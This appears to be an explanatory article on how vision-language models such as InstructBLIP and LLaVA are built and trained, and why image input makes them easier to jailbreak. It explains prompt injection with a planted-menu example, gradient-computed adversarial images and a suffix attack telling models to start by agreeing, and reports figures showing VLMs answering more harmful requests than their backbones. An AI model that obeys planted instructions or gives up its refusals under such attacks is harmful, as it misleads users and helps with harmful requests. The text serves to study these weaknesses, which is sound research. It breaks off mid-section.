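# Instruction-tuned vision-language models and their vulnerability to jailbreaks

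## What are vision-language models, instruction tuning and jailbreaks?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a street or a page of accounts and ask a question about it. Image input is now close to standard in leading assistants. In the lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) name ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as assistants that accept images. Some developers now train models on images and text together instead of adding image input to a text model. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), the open model family Qwen3.5 was trained natively on a mix of text, images and video.

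Developers also train these assistants to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request. Jailbreaks existed before models accepted images, and most early ones were cleverly worded text. Images give attackers a second kind of input to use, one that behaves differently from text because of how it enters the model.

### From pixels to vectors

The part of a VLM that writes the answer is a language model. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and what it computes is a probability for every token that might come next. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on VLMs, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these predictions:

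$$P(\text{text})=p(y_1)\cdot p(y_2\mid y_1)\cdot p(y_3\mid y_1,y_2)\cdots$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token, $y_2$ the second, and so on, and the bar means "given".

To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again. It repeats this about a hundred times to write a paragraph.

The network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it learned for that token during training. Tokens that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. In the smaller of the two Qwen3.5 models that *Ovis-Embedding* describes, each vector has 2,048 numbers. From this point on, the model works with a row of vectors instead of words. This makes it fairly easy to add pictures, because anything that a program can turn into vectors of the right length can go into the row.

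Vo divides a VLM into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image's pixels into a set of feature vectors. A connector converts those features into vectors that the language model can use. The language model, usually called the backbone, writes the answer.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street and asks what colour the bicycle is. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how LLaVA, an open VLM first released in 2023, processes the image. A program crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. The vision encoder, a network called CLIP that was trained to match pictures with their captions, produces one feature vector per patch. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a bit of spoke can also carry information about the wheel around it. The backbone cannot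 use these vectors directly because they belong to the encoder's own space. The connector therefore maps each one to a new vector, called a visual token, which has the same length as a word's embedding.

Meanwhile the question goes through the normal embedding step. If it comes to six tokens, the backbone receives 582 vectors in a row, 576 from the picture and then six from the question. It predicts the first token of the answer from all of them, and if training went well, "red" gets a high probability. In the notation above, each prediction has simply gained a condition:

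$$p(y_i \mid v_1,\dots,v_m,\;t_1,\dots,t_n,\;y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here the $v$ are the visual tokens, the $t$ are the question tokens, and the $y$ are the tokens of the answer so far.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes image vectors in the more recent Qwen 2.5 VL as entering the backbone's context "like the embedding of any other token". But while a text token's embedding always comes from a fixed set with one entry per vocabulary item, a visual token can be any vector that the encoder and connector can produce, and it need not match any word.

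Designs differ most in the connector. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, used a single matrix multiplication. InstructBLIP, also from 2023, uses the Q-Former, a small transformer that condenses the image features into a fixed number of vectors. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of feature vectors into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also adds visual features directly to the first three layers of the backbone, so the single row of vectors is a slight simplification for that model, but it still largely follows the same three-part scheme as LLaVA.

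Developers often start with a vision encoder and a language model that were trained separately, then train the connector to join them. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, and kept the other parts frozen, meaning that their weights did not change. They then trained all three parts on roughly a trillion more tokens. InstructBLIP's developers kept the encoder and the language model frozen throughout instruction tuning. Whether the language model is frozen affects safety as well as cost, because training that changes its weights can also change its refusals.

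### Following instructions and refusing them

A model that has only learned to predict the next token makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) describe this gap between predicting text and doing what users want, and name two techniques that developers mostly used at the time to close it. Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of an instruction and a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a second model, which imitates human preferences between answers, to steer the first model's answers.

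Visual instruction tuning applies the same idea to images. Each example contains an image, an instruction and the desired answer, and training raises the probability of that answer given the image and instruction. The resulting model can hold a conversation about an image. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a demonstration in which a user supplies a photograph of vegetables and jars of nuts and asks for a meal that would use them, and the model suggests a salad with step-by-step instructions.

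Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It can use the same methods as instruction tuning with different data, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, or preferences that rank a refusal above a helpful answer. But a developer can do instruction tuning without refusal training. A model tuned only on helpful answers to questions about charts and holiday photographs has not been taught when to refuse.

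Dai and colleagues, for example, sorted InstructBLIP's visual training data into eleven task categories, including captioning, question answering and image classification, and none of them consists of requests that the model should decline. Any refusals that InstructBLIP gives therefore almost certainly come from the backbone, which was trained beforehand. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this among the attacks available to someone who can modify the model's parameters.

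Refusal is also probabilistic. The model produces "I can't help with that" because training made those words a likely continuation of that kind of request, and the same request may get a different reply on another run. For this reason, Qi and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each instruction in a demonstration of their attack and counted the refusals by hand. An attacker only needs to find an input after which a refusal is no longer likely.

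### What counts as a jailbreak

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, trace the word "jailbreak" to the first iPhone in 2007, when people got around Apple's restrictions to install software it had not approved. In AI, jailbreaking similarly means getting around a restriction that the developer put there on purpose. As a harmless example, suppose the developer of a crossword app trained its model not to give away solutions. A user asks the model to play a retired crossword setter who reads his old answers aloud, and the model, in character, gives the user the solution they wanted, against the developer's wishes.

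In prompt injection, by contrast, a third party places instructions in content that the model will process, so that the model acts against its own user or operator. Suppose a tourist photographs a restaurant menu and asks for a fair summary. The restaurant has added small print telling any AI system to call the soup the best in town, and the model does so, misleading the tourist. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many such weaknesses to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Similarly, nothing in the format of the row of vectors described above marks the tourist's question as an instruction and the menu as data.

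People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a software developer, wrote on his weblog that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. Official usage does little to separate them, since Vassilev and colleagues call prompt injection "direct" when the user is the attacker and "indirect" when the instructions are planted in outside content. The narrower sense of prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party, is more useful for images because it separates two situations that need different defences.

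The classic adversarial example, an input altered to make a model get it wrong, is older than both and at first had nothing to do with refusals. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which only assign labels to pictures. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs, and they cite stop signs that were misclassified as speed limit signs. A person still sees a stop sign. The misclassification is an error but not a rule violation, because no rule restricted which labels the classifier could give.

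An adversarial example can also be a jailbreak, since the first term describes a technique and the second a purpose. Qi and colleagues, for example, used a VLM's weights to compute an image that made the model carry out requests it would otherwise refuse. An image whose pixels are computed this way is an adversarial image. An attacker could also use one for prompt injection, by placing it where someone else's assistant would process it.

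If the crossword app runs on a model that was never trained to withhold solutions, a user who asks for seven across and gets it has not jailbroken anything. The same applies in experiments, where before crediting an attack with a harmful answer, one needs to know whether the model would have given the same answer to the plain request. Some authors also use the word more broadly. Chen and colleagues at one point describe the jailbreak problem as the generation of "incorrect or inappropriate outputs", which would include a wrong date in a history essay. It seems better to keep the word for cases where there was a refusal to get around.

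### Describing an attack

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how much a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and read the replies, as any customer can. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and justify studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. Anyone can carry out a white-box attack on InstructBLIP because its developers released the model. The weights of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not public.

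An adversarial image is universal if it works for many different harmful requests on the same model, so an attacker can compute it once and reuse it. In older work on classifiers, "universal" instead describes a single pattern of noise that causes errors when added to most pictures. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was computed on. If attacks transferred reliably, keeping a model's weights secret would offer little protection, because an attacker could compute the image on an open model and use it against the closed one.

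The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{harmful requests answered under attack}}{\text{harmful requests tried}}$$

An attack that gets answers to 30 out of 100 requests has an attack success rate (ASR) of 30%. A person or another model judges which replies count as answers, and judges differ, so an ASR means little unless its source states who or what did the judging. It also needs to be compared with the model's answer rate without the attack, because a model without any refusal training could answer close to 100% of the requests anyway.

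### Where a picture helps the attacker

Image input adds four weaknesses to those of a text-only model. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker with the model's weights can use gradients to adjust them towards a chosen output, which is much harder to do with words. Developers teach refusals almost entirely through text, and Azulay and colleagues find that this training does not automatically carry over to harmful requests conveyed by a picture. Training a language model backbone to handle images can also make it less reliable at refusing harmful requests. Finally, images often come from strangers through web pages, documents or messages, so the person asking the question may not have chosen the image.

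## How is InstructBLIP built and trained?

InstructBLIP is an earlier model, BLIP-2, with one change to the connector and a further round of training. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) designed BLIP-2 to cut the cost of building a VLM. They froze an existing vision encoder and an existing language model, and trained only a small network, the Q-Former, to connect them. Vo treats this arrangement as a template, since a developer can swap in a different language model and retrain only the connector. Three of BLIP-2's four authors, all at the software company Salesforce, later worked on InstructBLIP, which came out in May 2023.

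Freezing the backbone also guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what a network learned earlier. But the backbone has only processed text, and it can't adapt to images while its weights are frozen. The Q-Former therefore has to do all the adapting, by producing vectors that a text-only model already responds to correctly.

### Inside the Q-Former

InstructBLIP, a model by Dai and colleagues, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its vision encoder, ViT-g/14, divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and outputs one feature vector for each of the 256 patches, plus one for the whole image. In the Hugging Face software library's version of the model, each of the 257 vectors contains 1,408 numbers.

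The Q-Former starts with 32 vectors called queries, each with 768 numbers. Their starting values are model parameters learned during training, and after that they are the same for every picture and question. The queries then pass through 12 transformer blocks, which add information from the picture to them.

Each block starts with self-attention, in which every query vector takes in information from the other 31. In every second block a cross-attention step follows, in which the query vectors take in information from the 257 image features. A small network then transforms each vector separately. Both kinds of attention are weighted averages. For a query vector $z$ and image features $x_1,\dots,x_{257}$, cross-attention computes

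$$s_j=\frac{(W_Q z)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad \text{update}=\sum_j w_j\,W_V x_j$$

Here the $W$ are matrices learned in training, and $d$ is the length of the vectors in the dot product. The score $s_j$ is high if feature $j$ matches the query. The exponentials turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so a feature with a high score dominates the average. The layer then adds the update to $z$. (A real layer does this 12 times in parallel with different matrices.)

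After the last block, a linear projection (one matrix multiplication plus a constant) changes the length of each of the 32 vectors from 768 to that of the backbone's word embeddings. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens, which go in front of the embedded text.

| Point in the model | Vectors | Numbers in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 50,176 pixels | 3 | 150,528 |
| Output of the vision encoder | 257 | 1,408 | 361,856 |
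| Output of the Q-Former | 32 | 768 | 24,576 |
| Input to the backbone | 32 | length of a word embedding | depends on the backbone |

The Q-Former's output has about a fifteenth as many numbers as the encoder's. Li and colleagues intended this bottleneck, which forces the Q-Former to drop most of what the encoder produces. They designed the Q-Former's training so that it would keep whatever is most relevant to text. LLaVA, by comparison, passes all 576 of its patch vectors to the backbone.

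Li and colleagues call the 32 vectors "soft visual prompts". A soft prompt steers a language model with vectors instead of words, and these vectors can be optimized by gradient descent. Since the language model is frozen, the image can change its answer only through the 32 vectors.

### Pretraining on captions

Li and colleagues trained the Q-Former on 129 million captioned images. Most of the images came from the web, where captions are often poor, so the researchers used an older captioning model to generate ten more captions for each web image. They ranked all eleven captions by how closely they matched the image, as measured by CLIP, and kept the best two.

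Pretraining had two stages. The first, called representation learning, used only the Q-Former and the frozen vision encoder, without the backbone. Its aim was to train the queries to extract the parts of an image that a caption would mention. For this purpose, the Q-Former can also process text. The text tokens pass through the same self-attention layers as the queries but have no cross-attention to the image, so visual information can reach them only through the queries.

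Li and colleagues trained with three losses at once. Each loss used its own attention mask, which determines which vectors can receive information from which others.

The contrastive loss teaches the model to match images with their own captions. The mask keeps queries and text entirely apart, so that neither can copy from the other. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors $z_1,\dots,z_{32}$ for the image and a single vector $t$ for the caption, and the similarity of the pair is that of the best match:

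$$s(I,T)=\max_{k}\; z_k\cdot t$$

Training then raises this similarity relative to that of the same image with other captions in the batch. In their usual form, losses of this type are

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(I,T)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(I,T_j)/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates them. A mirror-image term compares one caption with all the images. Frozen encoders help here, because they leave room in memory for more examples per batch and so for more wrong captions to compare against.

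The text generation loss trains the Q-Former to write the caption token by token. The text tokens can take in information from the queries and earlier text tokens, but the queries can't take in any from the text. So if the caption mentions a red umbrella, the queries must already have extracted the umbrella and its colour from the image features.

The matching loss trains the model to predict whether a caption belongs to an image. All queries and text tokens can attend to one another. A linear classifier scores each of the 32 query outputs, and their average is the matching score. For negative examples, Li and colleagues chose mismatched pairs that are easy to mistake for matches, because the model would learn very little from a picture of a dog paired with a caption about a cathedral.

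The second stage, generative learning, connects the Q-Former to the frozen backbone through the linear projection and trains it so that the backbone writes the caption. A backbone such as OPT, which continues a text, receives the visual tokens first and then generates the caption. FlanT5, the other family used, has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Its encoder receives the visual tokens and the first part of each caption, and the Q-Former is trained so that the decoder produces the second part.

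When Li and colleagues skipped the representation stage and trained with the backbone from the start, accuracy on questions about images was much lower for both kinds of backbone. With OPT, accuracy also fell sharply as training went on. They call this catastrophic forgetting, a slightly odd label because OPT's weights were frozen and only the connector could have got worse.

The whole process took little computing power for its time, with the largest version needing less than nine days on a single machine with 16 graphics processors. It answered 65.0% of questions correctly on VQAv2, a standard test of questions about photographs, without training on that task. Flamingo, an earlier VLM with 80 billion parameters, reached 56.3%.

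BLIP-2 could also follow some instructions about pictures, though it had trained only on captions. This ability must have come largely from the backbone. The versions with FlanT5, which was already instruction-tuned on text, did much better than those with OPT, which was not. On VQAv2, the version with a 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 scored 63.0%, while the one with a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT scored 52.6%. So at least some of what a backbone learned from text carries over when part of the input is an image. One might hope that refusals carry over too.

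### Letting the question into the Q-Former

In BLIP-2, the 32 visual tokens depend only on the image, so the backbone gets the same summary of a photograph whether the user asks about the colour of a bicycle or the name of a shop. If that summary leaves out the shop sign, the backbone cannot recover it.

Dai and colleagues modified BLIP-2 by giving the instruction to the Q-Former as well as to the language model. The queries attend to the instruction's tokens in the self-attention layers, so they already contain information about the instruction before they reach the image features through cross-attention.

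If the question about the earlier street photograph is "What colour is the bicycle?" and comes to six tokens, the Q-Former now works on 38 vectors (32 queries and six tokens). In the first block, self-attention mixes the question into the queries, then cross-attention mixes the image into the queries only. After 12 blocks, the model discards the six text vectors, projects the 32 queries and passes them to the backbone. The question follows them, this time in the backbone's own embeddings.

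The result depends on the question, as an example with invented numbers shows. It has one query and only three image features, for the bicycle, a shop sign and the sky. With the bicycle question, the scores $s_j$ are 3, 1 and 0. The formula above gives weights of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the update comes mostly from the bicycle feature. If the user asks "What is the shop called?" instead, the query takes in different words during self-attention, and the scores might become 1, 3 and 0. The bicycle now gets 11% and the sign 84%. The backbone therefore receives different visual tokens, although the pixels and the encoder's 257 feature vectors are the same in both cases.

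Li and colleagues had already fed the question into the Q-Former, for the same reason, when they fine-tuned BLIP-2 for question answering. Dai and colleagues describe the mechanism as novel, but the new part of InstructBLIP is using it for every kind of instruction during a single round of training on many tasks.

A universal adversarial image for InstructBLIP has to work even though each new request changes the visual tokens that the image produces.

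### The training data

Captions alone teach a model to describe pictures. To train and test broader abilities, Dai and colleagues gathered 26 public datasets in 11 task groups. They trained the model on 13 datasets and held out the other 13 for testing. They held out every dataset in four of the groups: visual reasoning, video question answering, conversations about an image, and image classification. A good score in one of these groups means that the model can do a type of task that was absent from its instruction tuning.

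The appendix lists only eight names for the 13 training datasets: COCO Caption, Web CapFilt, TextCaps, VQAv2, OKVQA, A-OKVQA, OCR-VQA and LLaVA-Instruct-150K. The total probably comes to 13 because three of the question-answering sets are used again for the reverse task of writing a question for a given answer, and because LLaVA-Instruct-150K has three parts.

Most of these datasets contain only images with captions or with questions and answers, not instructions. So the developers wrote 10 to 15 instruction templates for each task and picked one at random for each example. A captioning template might ask for a short description of the photo. Many of the reference answers are only a word or two long, and a model trained on them could learn to answer everything that way. To reduce this risk, the developers put words like "short" or "briefly" into some of the templates, so that the model could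 learn to be brief when asked. LLaVA-Instruct-150K needed no templates because it already consists of instructions with long answers written by GPT-4.

The datasets also differ enormously in size. Web CapFilt has 14 million image-text pairs and OKVQA has 9,000 training questions. If every dataset had the same chance of supplying the next example, the model would go through the small ones over and over and overfit to them. If the chance were proportional to size, the small ones would hardly appear at all. As a compromise, Dai and colleagues used the square root of the size. With $D$ datasets of sizes $S_1,\dots,S_D$, the chance that the next example comes from dataset $d$ is

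$$p_d=\frac{\sqrt{S_d}}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sqrt{S_i}}$$

Suppose there are only two datasets, with 10,000 and 1,000,000 examples. The square roots of their sizes are 100 and 1,000, so the small dataset supplies 100/1,100 of the training examples, or about 9%. If sampling were proportional to size, it would supply 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%. Each example in the small dataset therefore comes up ten times as often as each example in the large one. Dai and colleagues then adjusted some weights by hand. They lowered the weight of A-OKVQA, which is multiple-choice, and raised that of OKVQA, which requires free-form answers.

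During instruction tuning they trained only the Q-Former, which has 188 million parameters. The loss is the ordinary one for language models. For an image $x$, an instruction $t$ and a desired answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\big(y_i \mid v_1(x,t;\theta),\dots,v_{32}(x,t;\theta),\;t,\;y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the Q-Former's parameters. The visual tokens $v$ depend on the instruction as well as the image, which is the change from BLIP-2. To find out how to adjust $\theta$, the training program computes gradients backwards through the whole frozen backbone. The gradients can also continue through the vision encoder to the pixels, and attacks that compute adversarial images rely on this.

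Dai and colleagues trained four versions of InstructBLIP with the same vision encoder. Two use FlanT5, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, and two use Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training took at most 60,000 steps and less than a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna version used 128 examples per step, so it was trained on at most 7.7 million examples, roughly half the size of Web CapFilt alone.

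### Results on unseen datasets

With the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna backbone, instruction tuning raised the score on NoCaps, a captioning test with unfamiliar objects, from 103.9 to 121.9. This score measures how closely captions match human ones, and it can exceed 100. On iVQA, a set of questions about videos, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 51.0%, although the instruction-tuning data contained no videos. At test time, the model received four frames from each clip, or 128 visual tokens. The table shows selected results from Dai and colleagues for the larger version of each backbone.

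| Test | BLIP-2, Vicuna-13B | InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | BLIP-2, FlanT5-XXL | InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCaps (captions) | 103.9 | 121.9 | 98.4 | 120.0 |
| iVQA (videos) | 23.5 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 53.8 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 19.6 | 33.4 | 29.4 | 30.9 |
| ScienceQA (science questions with images) | 61.0 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 70.6 |
| Visual Dialog (conversations) | 45.1 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 48.5 |
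| VSR (spatial relations) | 50.9 | 52.1 | 68.2 | 65.6 |

As the last row shows, InstructBLIP falls short of the state of the art on VSR, although the abstract claims state-of-the-art performance on all 13 held-out datasets. In VSR, a model judges whether a statement about the positions of two objects is true or false. The best score in the paper's own table is 68.2%, from BLIP-2 with the larger FlanT5, while the best InstructBLIP model gets 65.6%. VSR is also an exception to the paper's statement that InstructBLIP consistently beats BLIP-2 with every backbone. The peer-reviewed version that Dai and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in its abstract repeats the claim about all 13 datasets.

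The mistake is small, since InstructBLIP wins 51 of the 52 comparisons in the full table (13 datasets and four backbones). Some of the wins are slim, though. With Vicuna, the gain on Visual Dialog is only 0.3 points, and on VSR both Vicuna models score close to the 50% expected from guessing.

To measure how much the instruction-aware Q-Former contributes, Dai and colleagues trained versions of InstructBLIP whose Q-Former doesn't receive the instruction, and left everything else the same. With the smaller FlanT5, the average over four of the training datasets fell from 94.1 to 89.8, and accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 70.4% to 63.4%. BLIP-2 with the same backbone scores 54.9% on ScienceQA, so 7 points of InstructBLIP's 15.5-point gain depend on giving the Q-Former the instruction. On iVQA with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, BLIP-2 scores 27.5%, InstructBLIP without this change 36.8%, and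 the full model 52.2%, so the change accounts for more than half of the gain. On VizWiz, the smaller FlanT5 version without it scores 25.1%, below BLIP-2's 29.8%.

Dai and colleagues' explanation for these drops is that the question guides the Q-Former towards informative parts of the image. The scores fit that explanation but don't directly show which regions the queries use. The square-root sampling rule usually made less difference. Without it, the ScienceQA score of the smaller FlanT5 version fell by 4.4 points, and one of the Vicuna scores rose slightly.

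Dai and colleagues also tested whether the instructions matter or whether training on many tasks is enough. They trained the same model on the same data without instructions, using two variants. One used only inputs and outputs, and the other added a short label naming the task and dataset. Both did about as well as InstructBLIP on the training datasets but no better than BLIP-2 on held-out datasets. This is fairly good evidence that the instructions produce the generalisation, although it comes from a single backbone.

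The backbone still shapes the model's behaviour after this training. Dai and colleagues found that the FlanT5 versions are better at multiple-choice questions and the Vicuna versions at open-ended ones. They attribute this to each backbone's own training data, since FlanT5 was trained mainly on academic benchmarks with many multiple-choice questions and Vicuna on open-ended instructions.

### No examples of refusal

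None of these tests measures whether InstructBLIP declines harmful requests. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, Dai and colleagues calculated the probability of each answer on a fixed list and took the most probable one, so the model couldn't have declined even if a refusal had been its most likely answer.

Refusals are missing from the training data as well. Seven of the eight training datasets consist of captions and question-answer pairs, and their templates only prompt for captions, questions or answers. The eighth, LLaVA-Instruct-150K, contains 23,000 detailed descriptions, 77,000 reasoning examples and 58,000 conversations. GPT-4 wrote its answers and sometimes refuses requests, so a few of them might be refusals, but the dataset was not meant to teach refusal. Of the 26 datasets, only HatefulMemes deals with harmful content. The model has to decide whether a meme is hateful,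 so the correct answer is "yes" or "no" rather than a refusal. InstructBLIP also never trained on HatefulMemes, because it was one of the held-out datasets.

In their broader impact statement, Dai and colleagues write that InstructBLIP inherits some shortcomings of the original language models, including made-up text and biased outputs. They advise against using it in any application without first assessing its safety and fairness there. Li and colleagues had given a similar warning about BLIP-2, and both papers treat the frozen backbone as a source of risk. The backbone's refusals probably also differ between versions, because FlanT5 was trained on academic benchmarks, which contain few requests that call for refusal, while Vicuna was trained on open-ended requests like those a chat assistant gets.

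If a program leaves out the 32 visual tokens and sends only text to the backbone, the Vicuna versions of InstructBLIP perform the same computation as Vicuna, because the backbone's weights are the same. Given the same text in the same format, they therefore assign the same probability to every possible answer, including every refusal. Sending a blank picture is not equivalent to leaving out the image, because the Q-Former turns a blank picture into 32 vectors too.

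When the input includes an image, the frozen weights guarantee much less about the model's behaviour. The backbone still computes the same function, but its input now starts with 32 vectors of a kind that Vicuna's developers never used in training it. Instruction tuning trained the Q-Former to produce vectors that make the desired answer in the training data likely, and that answer was practically always helpful. The loss has no term that penalises the Q-Former for producing vectors that also make refusals less likely.

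## Does teaching a language model to see weaken its refusals?

InstructBLIP's training could not change how Vicuna answers plain text, because it kept Vicuna's weights frozen. Many later developers also train the language model on images, which improves the VLM but changes the weights that its refusals depend on.

### From frozen to trained backbones

Flamingo, which the company DeepMind presented in 2022, has a frozen language model like InstructBLIP's, but images reach it by a different route. A resampler condenses each image into 64 vectors, which never join the row of word embeddings. Instead, the developers inserted new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers, and the text takes in information from the image there. In simplified form, such a layer changes the vector $h$ of a text token to

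$$h'=h+\tanh(\alpha)\cdot\text{CrossAttention}(h,\,v_1,\dots,v_{64})$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number that starts at zero. Since $\tanh(0)=0$, the new layers have no effect at first. Training therefore starts from the behaviour of the original language model and mixes images in gradually.

LLaVA's developers kept the connector simple and trained the backbone instead. They first trained only the connector, then trained both together on visual instructions. LLaVA-1.5, released later the same year, uses a small network as its connector and Vicuna-v1.5 as its backbone.

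According to *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), early VLMs with frozen backbones kept their language skills but fell short on tasks with images, so developers unfroze some or all of the backbone.

Training the backbone doesn't have to mean changing every weight. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer keeps each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

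$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training still changes what the backbone computes, so LoRA doesn't guarantee that refusals will be preserved either.

| Model | Connector | Visual tokens per image | Parts trained | Refusal training with images reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo (2022) | Resampler, plus cross-attention layers inside the backbone | 64 | Resampler and new layers | No |
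| InstructBLIP (2023) | Q-Former | 32 | Q-Former | No |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | Small network | 576 | Connector, then connector and backbone | No |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | Small network, plus features added to the backbone's first three layers | One per 2×2 block of features | Connector, then all parts | No |

Qwen3-VL's developers mixed text-only material into the training data to protect the backbone's language skills. About a third of the 1.2 million supervised fine-tuning examples contain no image or video. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, they also removed answers that could be harmful, and in a later stage rewarded answers for being helpful, accurate and suitable in style. Removing harmful answers keeps bad examples away from the model, but it doesn't add examples of refusal.

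Natively multimodal models such as Qwen3.5 learn from text and images together, so their refusals can't be compared with those of a text-only predecessor to see whether learning to see weakened them. One can only ask whether their refusal training covers both kinds of input.

### The same text before and after

Researchers already knew in 2023 that fine-tuning a text-only model on a small amount of new text can weaken its refusals. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) asked whether visual instruction tuning does the same, even if its data are mostly harmless. They gave the same text, without an image, to a base language model and to the trained copy of it inside a VLM, so any difference in the answers must come from the training.

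The researchers compared LLaVA-1.5 with its backbone, Vicuna-v1.5, in two sizes. They also compared MiniGPT-v2, a VLM trained with LoRA, with its backbone, Llama-2-7B-Chat. One test used AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions. The researchers sent each instruction once unchanged and once with a suffix telling the model to begin its answer by agreeing. This simple attack exploits next-token prediction, because an answer that begins by agreeing is likely to comply.

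The other test, XSTest, contains 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to "shoot" a photo. A good model refuses the unsafe questions and answers the harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered. "Cleaned" models are copies of LLaVA that the researchers retrained after removing training examples that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

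| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with suffix | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned | 5.8 | 73.3 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.4 | 49.8 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1 | 74.2 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned | 1.7 | 63.5 | 6.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
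| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

All three VLMs answered more harmful requests than their backbones on every test. The larger LLaVA still refused nearly all plain AdvBench requests, answering about 11 compared with about 2 for its backbone. Under the suffix attack, however, it answered 74.2%, compared with 49.8% for its backbone. MiniGPT-v2 answered 19.0% of the plain requests, all of which Llama-2-7B-Chat had refused, so users could have encountered this failure without trying to jailbreak the model. The attack raised MiniGPT-v2's answer rate by only a few more points.

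These figures depend on a crude test, in which the researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that such matching undercounts refusals by fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes a model's style. If LLaVA declines in different words from Vicuna, the test could have counted some of its refusals as compliance.

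Zong and colleagues repeated the count with Llama-Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content. The larger LLaVA's answer rate under attack still rose from 65.4% to 82.1%, and MiniGPT-v2's on plain requests from 2.1% to 12.5%. But the increase for the smaller 7B LLaVA under attack nearly disappeared (81.0% before, 81.2% after), and the larger LLaVA answered 1% of the unsafe XSTest questions both before and after. Llama-Guard also makes mistakes, such as classifying a fake product review as safe, which is one reason the researchers preferred phrase matching. Together, the two sets of results are good evidence that refusals weakened, but the size of the effect is uncertain, especially for the 7B model.

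Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, compared three VLMs with their backbone language models: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat. They asked each model 40 questions about prohibited activities, both plainly and inside each of four jailbreak prompts from earlier research, making 40 plain and 160 disguised requests. The VLMs received each request twice, once with a blank white image and once with a related picture. The researchers labelled the 1,800 answers by hand instead of using automatic judges.

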